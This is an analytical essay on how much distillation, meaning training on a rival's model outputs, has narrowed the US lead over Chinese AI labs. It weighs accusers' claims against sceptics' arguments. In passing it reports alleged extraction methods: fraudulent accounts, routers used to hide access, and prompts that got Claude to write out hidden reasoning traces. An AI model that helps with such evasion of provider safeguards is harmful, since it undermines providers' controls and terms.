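# Evidence on how much of a rival's AI lead distillation erases

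## How a lab learns from a rival's model, and what a lead in months means

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers first used it to transfer the abilities of a large model to a smaller, cheaper one, and they still do. It has also become a source of dispute between the United States and China. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models over the internet, accuse Chinese labs of training competing models on the replies.

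Sources disagree on how much distillation has helped the Chinese labs. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official says Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

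A provider is a company that serves a model to customers and keeps records of their traffic. A follower is a lab whose best model trails the best in the world. Providers report the amount of suspected distillation in exchanges, each of which is one prompt and the model's reply.

### Full probabilities and plain text

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a paper by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). An image classifier gives a probability to every label it knows, and the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A student model trained on the whole list of probabilities learns these similarities, which it would not learn from the label "BMW"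 alone.

The trouble is that a good classifier puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so the informative numbers are minute. Hinton and his co-authors dealt with this by adding a "temperature", $T$, to the formula that turns the model's raw score $z_i$ for each label into a probability $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ flattens them, so the student can learn more from the small ones. For example, a teacher might give a handwritten 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. At $T = 20$, the 3 has half the weight of the 2, and the 7 has a little over a third of the weight of the 2.

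Distillation worked well on a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened probabilities. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to teach the student. After they corrected a single setting, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

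This is soft-label distillation. A language model is also a classifier, whose labels are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. To distil it in the original way, a developer would take the teacher's probabilities $p_i$ for every possible next token and train the student to minimize $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ at each position in the text. But a commercial service returns only the text, which it generates by picking one token at each step. The customer can therefore only minimize $-\log q_k$, where $k$ is the single token drawn from the teacher's distribution at that position.

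In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation in the original technical sense is impossible through a paid interface, and that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the modern usage an abuse of terminology. That usage has prevailed, however, so the original technique now needs a qualifier.

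A small academic project shows that modern distillation can be simple and doesn't require access to the inside of the rival's model. AsiaOne reports that in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a little further.

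Labs still use soft-label distillation on their own models, where they can see every probability the teacher assigns. Several labs now train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and web search, and then distil them into one general model. The general model writes its own attempts, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward those of the relevant specialist. The Chinese lab DeepSeek did this with more than ten specialists for its V4 model, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. The word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report may therefore refer only to the lab's own models, so it doesn't prove that the lab distilled a rival's. Timbers, who worked on such recipes at the Allen Institute for AI, suspects that Chinese labs distil both their own specialists and the leading closed models.

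### What a teacher can supply at each stage

Developers build a language model in stages, and a rival's model is useful in different ways at each.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. No one could buy that much text from a provider, but a teacher model can clean it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists filtering out duplicates, errors and junk among a teacher's uses, along with writing new text. Lambert thinks most distillation is this fairly dull work, in which a developer uses a great many of the teacher's tokens to refine existing data into a few good ones. An exchange with a teacher therefore may not appear as an example in any training set.

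Mid-training continues the same exercise on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data with more mathematics, code and worked solutions. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, become valuable at this stage because a student model trained on many of them starts to produce such working itself. American providers mostly hide the traces or show a summary, but there are ways around this. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such a reconstruction may differ from the working that led to the answer, but it may still be good training material.

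The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce example answers. A teacher's replies can be used here almost unchanged. For models that act as agents, an answer can be a long record of tool use, including the commands the teacher issued, the results, and how it recovered from a mistake. Anthropic names tool use and agentic coding among the main targets of the campaigns it describes. More examples do not always help, and Interconnects reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

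The last stage is reinforcement learning, and its most important form today uses verifiable rewards. The student attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A teacher can contribute much less at this stage, because the method adjusts what the student itself does. Lambert points out that generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and that the attempts cannot come from another model.

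A teacher model can still supply the problems, and it can grade answers that no simple program can check. CNAS observes that checking a sum takes little ability, but judging whether a whole codebase has been translated correctly into another programming language takes a very capable model. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used the grades in a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts.

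The stages also depend on one another. In reinforcement learning, a student that solves none of its practice problems earns no rewards and learns nothing from them. Fine-tuning on good examples raises the share it can solve, so a teacher's text can improve the results of a later stage in which the student never sees that text. The two sides disagree about the size of this indirect effect, which has probably changed over time. OpenAI's InstructGPT, in 2022, was first trained on demonstrations by people and then with a fairly modest amount of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, relied mainly on reinforcement learning, so even a good measurement of distillation's value in 2023 may be a poor guide to its value in 2026.

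### Permission

Distillation causes little controversy when a lab does it with its own models. Anthropic calls the technique "widely used and legitimate" and says frontier labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their models. OpenAI sells customers tools for it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, drew the example answers for its Olmo 3 model largely from the outputs of Qwen and DeepSeek, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

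Distillation is not in itself illegal, AsiaOne notes, although US officials have warned Chinese regulators that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. The dispute is mostly over contracts and access. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, calls authorization "the key distinction." OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict it without permission. Anthropic also offers no commercial access to Claude in China, so a lab there breaks the rules by using the model at all.

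Whether a lab had permission to use a rival's replies has no bearing on how much a student model learns from them, though it may well be the key distinction for law and policy. The student learns the same thing from a reply whether the lab obtained it through a fraudulent account or under a license, and a lab could in principle break every clause in the contract without gaining anything.

### Lag, and months erased

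Suppose that the best model in the world first scores 150 on some test on January 1, and that a follower's best model first scores 150 on September 1. The follower's lag, at that score, is eight months. Suppose also that without any of its rival's outputs to train on, the same follower would have reached 150 on December 1. Its lag would then have been eleven months, and distillation erased three of them:

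months erased = lag without distillation − lag with distillation = 11 − 8 = 3

Anyone can work out the eight-month figure from release dates and test scores, but the eleven-month figure can't be looked up because it describes events that did not happen.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example of the observable part. The first Chinese model to surpass it on the index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests appeared in May 2024, fourteen months later. Even this observable lag depends on which tests are used and what counts as catching up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it similar to an American model about eight months older, but on the tests DeepSeek had picked itself, V4 Pro looked similar to models about two months old. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026 at four months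 if a statistical near-tie counts as catching up, and at six if the follower's estimated score must be higher.

A lead in months also depends on how fast the frontier is improving, so it can grow while the gap in points stays the same. If a follower is eight points behind and the frontier is rising by two points a month, the lag is four months. If the frontier slows to one point a month and the follower stays eight points behind, the lag grows to eight months.

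### Did it happen, how much, and what was it worth?

Public debate tends to conflate whether a lab trained on a rival's outputs, how much it took from the rival, and how many months this saved. Only the months saved matter for the size of the American lead, and they are the hardest to estimate.

Anthropic's announcement gives the number of exchanges and fraudulent accounts, which is evidence of how much the labs took. It then states that the labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", which is a claim about how much the exchanges helped. The claim may be true, but the number of exchanges cannot establish it. The same million exchanges might give one lab its first decent examples of a skill it had no means of teaching, while giving another only a slightly cleaner version of data it already had. Interconnects expects gains to be uneven in this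 way, and very large where a lab lacks its own full training pipeline for a skill.

A shrinking gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. Good engineering could also shrink the gap, and SCSP, which is alarmed about distillation, grants that test scores alone cannot distinguish the two causes.

Still, the number of months depends on the other two answers. If a lab took nothing from its rival, directly or through some other model, distillation saved it no time. If it took a little, the time saved depends heavily on what it took and at which stage it used it. The number also depends on what we assume the lab would have done instead. It might have paid human experts to write the examples, used its own earlier models, or turned to another company's open-weight model. The last option complicates the estimate, because the open-weight model may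 itself have learned from an American one. Cutting off a single lab could therefore give quite a different number from cutting off all of them at once.

Distillation is also only one way American work reaches Chinese models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list it alongside smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the help Chinese developers get from using American models. When a Chinese engineer uses Claude to debug the code for a training run, the time saved does not count toward the months that distillation erased unless the lab trains on what Claude wrote.

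## The case that distillation erased much of the lead

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and models have improved mostly because labs trained them with more computing power. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Some American companies and officials argue that Chinese developers make up for much of their shortage of computing power by distilling American models.

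### A small lag on little computing power

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, states the puzzle most fully. It cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans which projects that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of global computing capacity. The same article puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months.

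Anthropic disputes the obvious alternative explanation, clever engineering, arguing that labs discover better training methods by running experiments, which require chips. A lab short of chips should therefore make fewer discoveries and fall further behind over time. Distillation can offset some of this disadvantage, because training on a rival model's answers gives the follower some of the benefit of experiments it didn't run.

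This is a reasonable argument, but Chinese labs train on more than Huawei's chips. Anthropic's paper cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The more of these chips the labs use, the less distillation is needed to explain why they lag so little. Anthropic attributes the small size of the lag to the labs' talent, their ways around export controls and their distillation, but does not say how much each contributed.

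### Effort, risk and choice of targets

Chinese labs have also worked to get access to American models, which suggests that they find them useful. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and described "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had hidden their access behind third-party routers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that "virtually all of China's leading labs" now distil American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending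 lead*).

CNAS infers most directly that distillation helps the firms that use it. It argues that these firms are capable, well funded and in a cutthroat market, so if distillation were not helping them, "it would be a remarkable strategic error."

But the accusers also say the campaigns cost the labs very little. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman's sympathetic account of the accusers' case, says the labs went ahead because the expected cost was "trivial relative to the value extracted." Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, also describes the labs' costs as minimal. A lab will run a nearly free campaign even if it saves only a few weeks, so the labs' decision to go ahead is weak evidence that the benefit is large.

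The choice of targets is more informative. The three campaigns Anthropic described in February targeted skills such as tool use and agentic coding, which it regards as Claude's most distinctive strengths. According to SCSP, the targets of a later campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, included software engineering and tasks that take many steps. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, calls step-by-step reasoning the most expensive capability to build and the one in which American labs lead most clearly. Labs that wanted only cheap text would have less reason to be so selective. Copying the skills in which a follower is furthest behind could also remove more of the lead than the same number of exchanges on random subjects.

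CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation might produce that pattern, since practical skills may be easier to extract. But CNAS acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if Chinese labs had simply put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

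### Imitation in place of discovery

To train a model to repair software without help, a lab needs problems, solutions and a way to grade attempts, and it must find by trial and error which mixture improves the model. American developers can buy this material from specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mechanize. China's equivalent industry is less developed, which CNAS takes as a sign that Chinese labs depend on distillation for the data.

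A teacher model can supply much of the same material and runs on the provider's servers, so the follower can keep its own scarce chips for training. CNAS quotes a Fudan University researcher, Wang Xiang, who wants Chinese AI companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts." Anthropic's policy paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that labs distil to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. These remarks support the claim that distillation is common and saves effort, but they are much less useful for estimating how much later the same models would have appeared without it.

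Wildeford and Bearman compare distillation to working out a famous restaurant's recipe by ordering the dish hundreds of times. To explain why chips still matter, Chhabra says, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen."

Small savings might also compound. Good examples make later reinforcement learning more productive. According to CNAS, developers can then use the improved model's outputs to train its successor. Other Chinese labs can distil from the resulting model, which is often open-weight, without contacting an American provider. Wildeford and Bearman add that better coding models speed up AI research itself, so a lab that copies coding skill can also do its later research faster.

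If the compounding is strong, the time saved accumulates over several generations of models. An experiment that removed the teacher's data from one training run would miss most of that effect, which makes it harder to check. Each step in this process is plausible, but CNAS does not estimate the size of any of them.

In defending export controls, Anthropic claimed that the Chinese advances "depend in significant part" on extracted capabilities. Critics cite the rapid progress of Chinese models as evidence that clever engineering can get around the controls. Anthropic replies that much of this progress was not independent, and that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips.

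### How large an effect the accusers claim

Most of the accusers' statements about how much distillation helps contain no number. The strongest official statement is a September 2026 joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. That ranks distillation above the labs' other methods, but a lab could build its strategy around distillation and still lose only a few months if it had to stop.

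OpenAI's phrase "free-ride" implies a benefit but doesn't indicate its size. Anthropic says that distillation delivers powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost of independent development, but doesn't specify either fraction. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also described the benefit in terms of cost in a memorandum of April 23, 2026. According to the summary in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), distillation campaigns let foreign actors release models that seem to match American ones far more cheaply.

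Chhabra has given a number of months. At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months, and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" had Chinese firms not distilled, Seth reported. He repeated the estimate of the current lead in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Stanford podcast, but there he put the lead without distillation "closer to around 18 months." Subtracting one from the other gives the months erased:

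| Occasion | Lead without distillation | Lead now | Months erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 12 to 18 | 6 to 9 | 3 to 12 |
| Podcast | about 18 | 6 to 9 | 9 to 12 |

On the podcast's figures, distillation has erased between half and two-thirds of the lead that America would otherwise have. On the Aspen figures, it may have erased as little as a quarter. Both estimates depend on how large the lead would be without distillation, and Chhabra did not explain on either occasion how he arrived at that number. When he said at Aspen that "we actually do have a pretty good handle on the lead," he was talking about the current lead.

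The size of the current lead is also open to dispute. The day after Chhabra spoke at Aspen, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the model had caught up with those that defined the frontier only weeks earlier. Chhabra still put the lead at six to nine months on the podcast, which came after the release. If the current lead were actually two months, and would be eighteen without distillation, then distillation and everything that interacts with it would have to account for the sixteen-month difference.

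Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was more cautious on the same podcast. Baker's best guess for the lead was about six months. Baker thought distillation gives Chinese labs "a leg up," but that they employ very talented researchers and would have very capable models without it. Two leading accusers roughly agree on the current lead, but only one has said how much distillation reduced it.

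Anthropic's policy paper gives a lead of 12 to 24 months as what America might secure by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. This is not an estimate of how much lead distillation has already erased. The range includes Chhabra's 18 months for distillation alone, which is a little odd, since closing two channels should gain more than closing one. But the effects may overlap, because a lab needs chips to use what it extracts. For example, a follower might trail by 8 months now, by 16 if it lost either channel, and by 18 if it lost both. Distillation and chips would then each account for 8 months separately but only 10 together, so adding the separate estimates would overstate the total.

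SCSP's October 2026 report measures the lead by test scores. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP presents this convergence alongside the alleged distillation campaigns, but warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese labs with real engineering gains.

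The gap narrowed fastest more than a year before Anthropic published its first counts of exchanges, and it widened again during most of 2025. Chinese labs may well have distilled heavily in the earlier period without anyone reporting it, and the frontier may have moved faster later. But the changes in the gap don't match the timing of the known campaigns closely enough to support an estimate.

Some who favor a tough response acknowledge that distillation's contribution is uncertain. The *Just Security* article arguing for sanctions accepts that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab. Wildeford and Bearman call the amount of capability it transfers "unclear and disputed."

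### Close behind, but short of the original

A sentence in the White House memorandum seems to undercut the case. Kratsios wrote that models built by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original," although they "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks." If the copies are inferior, it is hard to see how they could have erased the lead.

A follower can lose every comparison with the frontier and still be much closer to it than it would have been without distillation. Chhabra says that distillation "doesn't take you right up to the frontier. It keeps you behind." By Chhabra's figures, the Chinese labs are still at least six months behind, so one would expect an incomplete copy.

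That does not address the words "appear" and "select benchmarks." If distillation raises scores on well-known tests more than it raises ability in real work, it hides part of the lead rather than erasing it. Suppose a lab would trail by fifteen months without distillation, but with it trails by six months on the usual benchmarks and twelve on unfamiliar tasks. Judging by the benchmarks, distillation erased nine months of the lead, but in practice it erased three.

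Wildeford and Bearman similarly warn against overestimating how much Chinese labs can do independently. They compare the situation to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked much closer to the frontier on DeepSeek's chosen tests than on CAISI's. This shows that the choice of benchmarks can matter a great deal, though not that distillation caused the difference. An accuser who relies on the memorandum therefore has to measure the lag on tasks that the student model was unlikely to have prepared for, and may find that distillation erased less of the lead.

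### Students that beat their teachers

Noah Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, criticizes the memorandum from the opposite side. Lebovic had models attempt ten simulated break-ins based on security flaws he and his colleagues had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so a model could not have memorized them. A perfect score meant the model had found and exploited the flaw by itself.

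On Lebovic's test, GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which it was allegedly distilled from. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also outperformed Opus, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop in compressed form beat it in some scenarios. Lebovic agrees that the White House's description was accurate a few months earlier. The previous generation's large Qwen model had good public scores but did far worse on his test. But he concludes that a distilled model's abilities are no longer just a subset of its teacher's.

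A student model can surpass its teacher, which removes one reason to doubt that the lead could shrink so far. The student can also learn from its own attempts or combine what it learns from several teachers. But Lebovic also found that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both outperformed GLM 5.1, so the student passed an older teacher without catching up to the frontier.

His result also complicates the accusers' case because GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 at these tasks, and copying Opus 4.6 cannot fully explain that advantage. The more of a model's ability comes from other sources, the harder it is to attribute the months saved to distillation. However, ten scenarios in one field are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and GLM 5.1 is only alleged to have learned from Opus. Opus may also have done worse partly because it refused some of the break-ins, rather than because it lacked the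 skill. Baker says that Chinese models readily do things that American labs work hard to prevent.

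## The case that distillation explains little of the catching up

Some researchers who train language models think the accusers greatly overrate distillation. Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in a June 2026 blog post that distillation is helpful but "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs", and that losing it would not hamper them much. Lambert took a similar view in Interconnects in February and has defended it since. Both know the technique first-hand, because Zyphra distils other models and Lambert's Olmo models were trained partly on other models' outputs.

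### Why another model's answers cannot replace the student's own

Their main argument is that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works on the student's own attempts. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a student with parameters $\theta$ writes the answer $y$, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each training step then moves the parameters in the direction

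$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The average runs over answers the student itself would write. If a lab puts in Claude's answers instead, it averages over the wrong set. In principle, it could correct for this by weighting each answer by the student's probability of writing it divided by Claude's. But the provider doesn't reveal Claude's probabilities. Even if it did, over thousands of tokens that ratio is nearly always close to zero and occasionally enormous, so the estimate would be mostly noise. If the lab skips the weighting and trains only on Claude's correct answers, it is doing supervised fine-tuning.

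Chinese labs now do a lot of training after that point. According to Lambert's review of published training recipes, Z.ai trained GLM-5 with one round of fine-tuning followed by three of reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert infers that distillation matters less than it used to, because fine-tuning now supplies much less of a model's final performance than it once did. Neither he nor Millidge says what share of the improvement comes from each stage.

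### The starting point

Reinforcement learning works only if the student model sometimes succeeds, and Millidge accepts that a teacher's reasoning traces are an excellent way to get it to that point. But a lab can also have the student try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the attempts that a program marks correct, and repeat. Millidge says this works "perfectly fine", if somewhat inefficiently, and notes that DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model without any traces to start from.

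He adds that getting the first successes is rarely what delays a lab. It is harder to build varied tasks the student cannot pass by cheating, to write checkers that seldom make mistakes, and to keep training stable when some attempts come from a slightly outdated copy of the student. A lab has to solve these problems with its own engineering.

However, a better start might save a great deal of computing. Suppose a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries, and the lab generates 16 attempts at each problem. It will get at least one success on only 1.6% of the problems, and the student learns nothing from the rest. If fine-tuning on a teacher's examples raises the success rate to one in twenty, the lab will get at least one success on 56% of them. Without that fine-tuning, the lab can still get successes on as many problems, but it needs far more attempts, and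 Chinese labs are short of the chips to generate them. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) combined.

So "somewhat inefficient" could mean a long delay for a lab with few chips. Millidge is probably right about mathematics and ordinary coding, where students already succeed fairly often before this stage begins. His argument is weaker for skills that are new to the student. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, says a stronger teacher turns part of an expensive process of discovery into a cheaper learning problem.

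### Grading answers and writing tasks

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a follower can have the best American models grade its own model's attempts. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast by Lambert and Florian Brand, Lambert objects that this would be too expensive and slow. He recalls a figure of 20 to 40 million attempts for one company's final run. At a guessed price of a dollar per grade, the grading would cost $20 million to $40 million. A lab's own grader, tailored to the task, might work just as well.

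A lab doesn't have to send every attempt to its rival for grading, however. It could buy a hundred thousand grades, train its own model to imitate them, and use that model for the rest of the run. Lambert suspects that DeepSeek used its Claude exchanges either for a small experiment or to "initialize an internal model." He thinks there were too few exchanges to matter much, but even a small set of grades could affect a whole run if the lab used it to train a good grader. Lambert's *The distillation panic* describes a similar chain, in which a GPT model supplies examples for training a small model that converts PDFs to text, and the small model then produces the training data for a third. Lambert asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT, which is hard to answer clearly.

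A teacher could also help create the tasks. Lambert and Brand say the frontier of data work is now producing problems that are hard for today's models and that a student cannot game. If Chinese labs get Claude to draft such problems and the programs that check them, distillation helps with the bottleneck that Millidge says a lab must clear by itself.

### Paying experts instead

American labs also learn from other people's examples, but they buy them from human experts through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Millidge describes this as Western labs distilling from people, while Chinese labs distil from Western labs and from each other. China has plenty of experts who could write the same material. On this view, its labs use Claude because hiring people is "expensive slow and annoying", and cutting off their access would mostly raise their costs.

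This is already a large industry in America. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, and investors have valued Mercor at $10 billion, according to Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*. A small amount of expert work can also improve a model a lot. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report that fewer than 1,000 examples from Mercor's experts, used in reinforcement learning, nearly doubled an open model's score on a test of work in banking, consulting and law. Mercor sells such examples and wrote the test, so this result is close to a best case.

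A Chinese lab could replace a teacher model with human experts much more easily for a narrow skill than for the bulk of its training data, because the cost depends on how many examples it needs. If experts charge $200 an hour, a thousand tasks that take ten hours each cost $2 million, which is affordable. But Lambert puts the usual fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. At the same rate, writing a million answers that take an hour each would cost $200 million.

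Lambert is less optimistic than Millidge about this substitute. In a May 2026 interview, Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, he said he doesn't see Chinese labs paying for expert data in law, healthcare and finance, and expects the American lead in those fields to grow. The labs he visited that spring thought poorly of the data on sale and made some of their own. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of labs that wanted to buy, though Brand was not sure the labs had been candid with them earlier.

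A Beijing researcher told Shao that American labs often buy niche datasets under exclusive contracts, and that Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end and then pay a tenth or a twentieth of the price. If this is common, it supports Millidge's claim that there are substitutes for distillation. It also shows that substitutes can have drawbacks, because a dataset that arrives three months late may add up to three months to the lag.

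There may also be a limit to what human experts can teach models. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay experts to teach their models, but OpenAI's models are beginning to outgrow these teachers. A follower with weaker models would reach that point later.

### Strong models are often poor teachers

A lab that obtains a rival's best reasoning traces still has to work out how to use them. According to Lambert and Brand, the best open collection of reasoning examples still relies on QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. Many researchers have tried and failed to improve on it by substituting answers from much stronger models. One possible reason is that the earlier training data of the models being taught resembles Qwen's output too closely, in which case a lab would have to redo that training before another model's traces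 could help. Lambert doesn't know whether a free supply of Claude's traces would make an Olmo model smarter.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 400*, describes related research on soft-label distillation, in which improving the teacher eventually stopped helping the student because the better teacher was too hard for the student to imitate. Clark compares this to sending a five-year-old to a postgraduate mathematics tutor.

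If an old open-weight model is often the best teacher, blocking access to Claude should do little to slow a follower. I think this is less true of the leading Chinese labs, because the gap in learning capacity should shrink as the student gets larger, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Lambert suspects that the Chinese labs have found ways to make strong teachers work, though he doesn't know what they are. MiniMax turned to Anthropic's newest model within a day of its release, which suggests that at least one lab expected a stronger teacher to be a better one.

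Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with GLM or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs. This is a good argument that distillation alone doesn't make a strong model. But a lab that already has good engineers and a working reinforcement learning system may gain far more from the same outputs than a lab without them.

### Moonshot's defense of Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through distillation. American officials said the models it distilled included Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and mocked the idea that a frontier model could be trained in 15 days, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 for general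 use on June 9, so the interval was probably closer to five weeks. That is still very short, and Lambert agrees that Fable 5 likely had no impact on K3 as a teacher. The dates do not rule out help from earlier versions of Claude, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling in February.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credits K3's improvement to original changes in its architecture. According to the Chinese article *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026), he said that a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of training data as Moonshot would otherwise get from 40 trillion. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 overall. Gains this large would be a serious objection to Anthropic's argument that a lab short of chips cannot get to a small lag through engineering.

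Architectural improvements would mostly help pretraining, however. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) than in pretraining. If architecture explained most of K3's success, one would expect it to be closer in pretraining. Skilled reinforcement learning could also explain the relatively strong post-training, so this does not point to distillation in particular.

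Dean Ball of OpenAI gave Moonshot some support. Although he criticized K3's release as an open-weight model, he conceded that distillation could not account for its performance, Li reports. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Both statements are about whether distillation alone is enough to produce such models. They are consistent with Chhabra's estimate of an 18-month lead without distillation, which already assumes that Chinese labs can build good models by themselves, only later.

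Other Chinese responses have less technical content. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that Chinese firms had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) includes no evidence from Tian on how much either contributed. Alibaba, which Anthropic was accusing at the time, had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

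### What Lambert concedes

Lambert makes two concessions that bring him closer to the accusers than his conclusion suggests. The first is that a rival's outputs can help a lot with a skill the follower doesn't yet know how to teach its own model. His example is CritPt, a test of research physics on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect some problems, have a frontier model answer them, and use the results to start its own training. Lambert and Brand say a lab might gain "a few months on a specific domain" this way.

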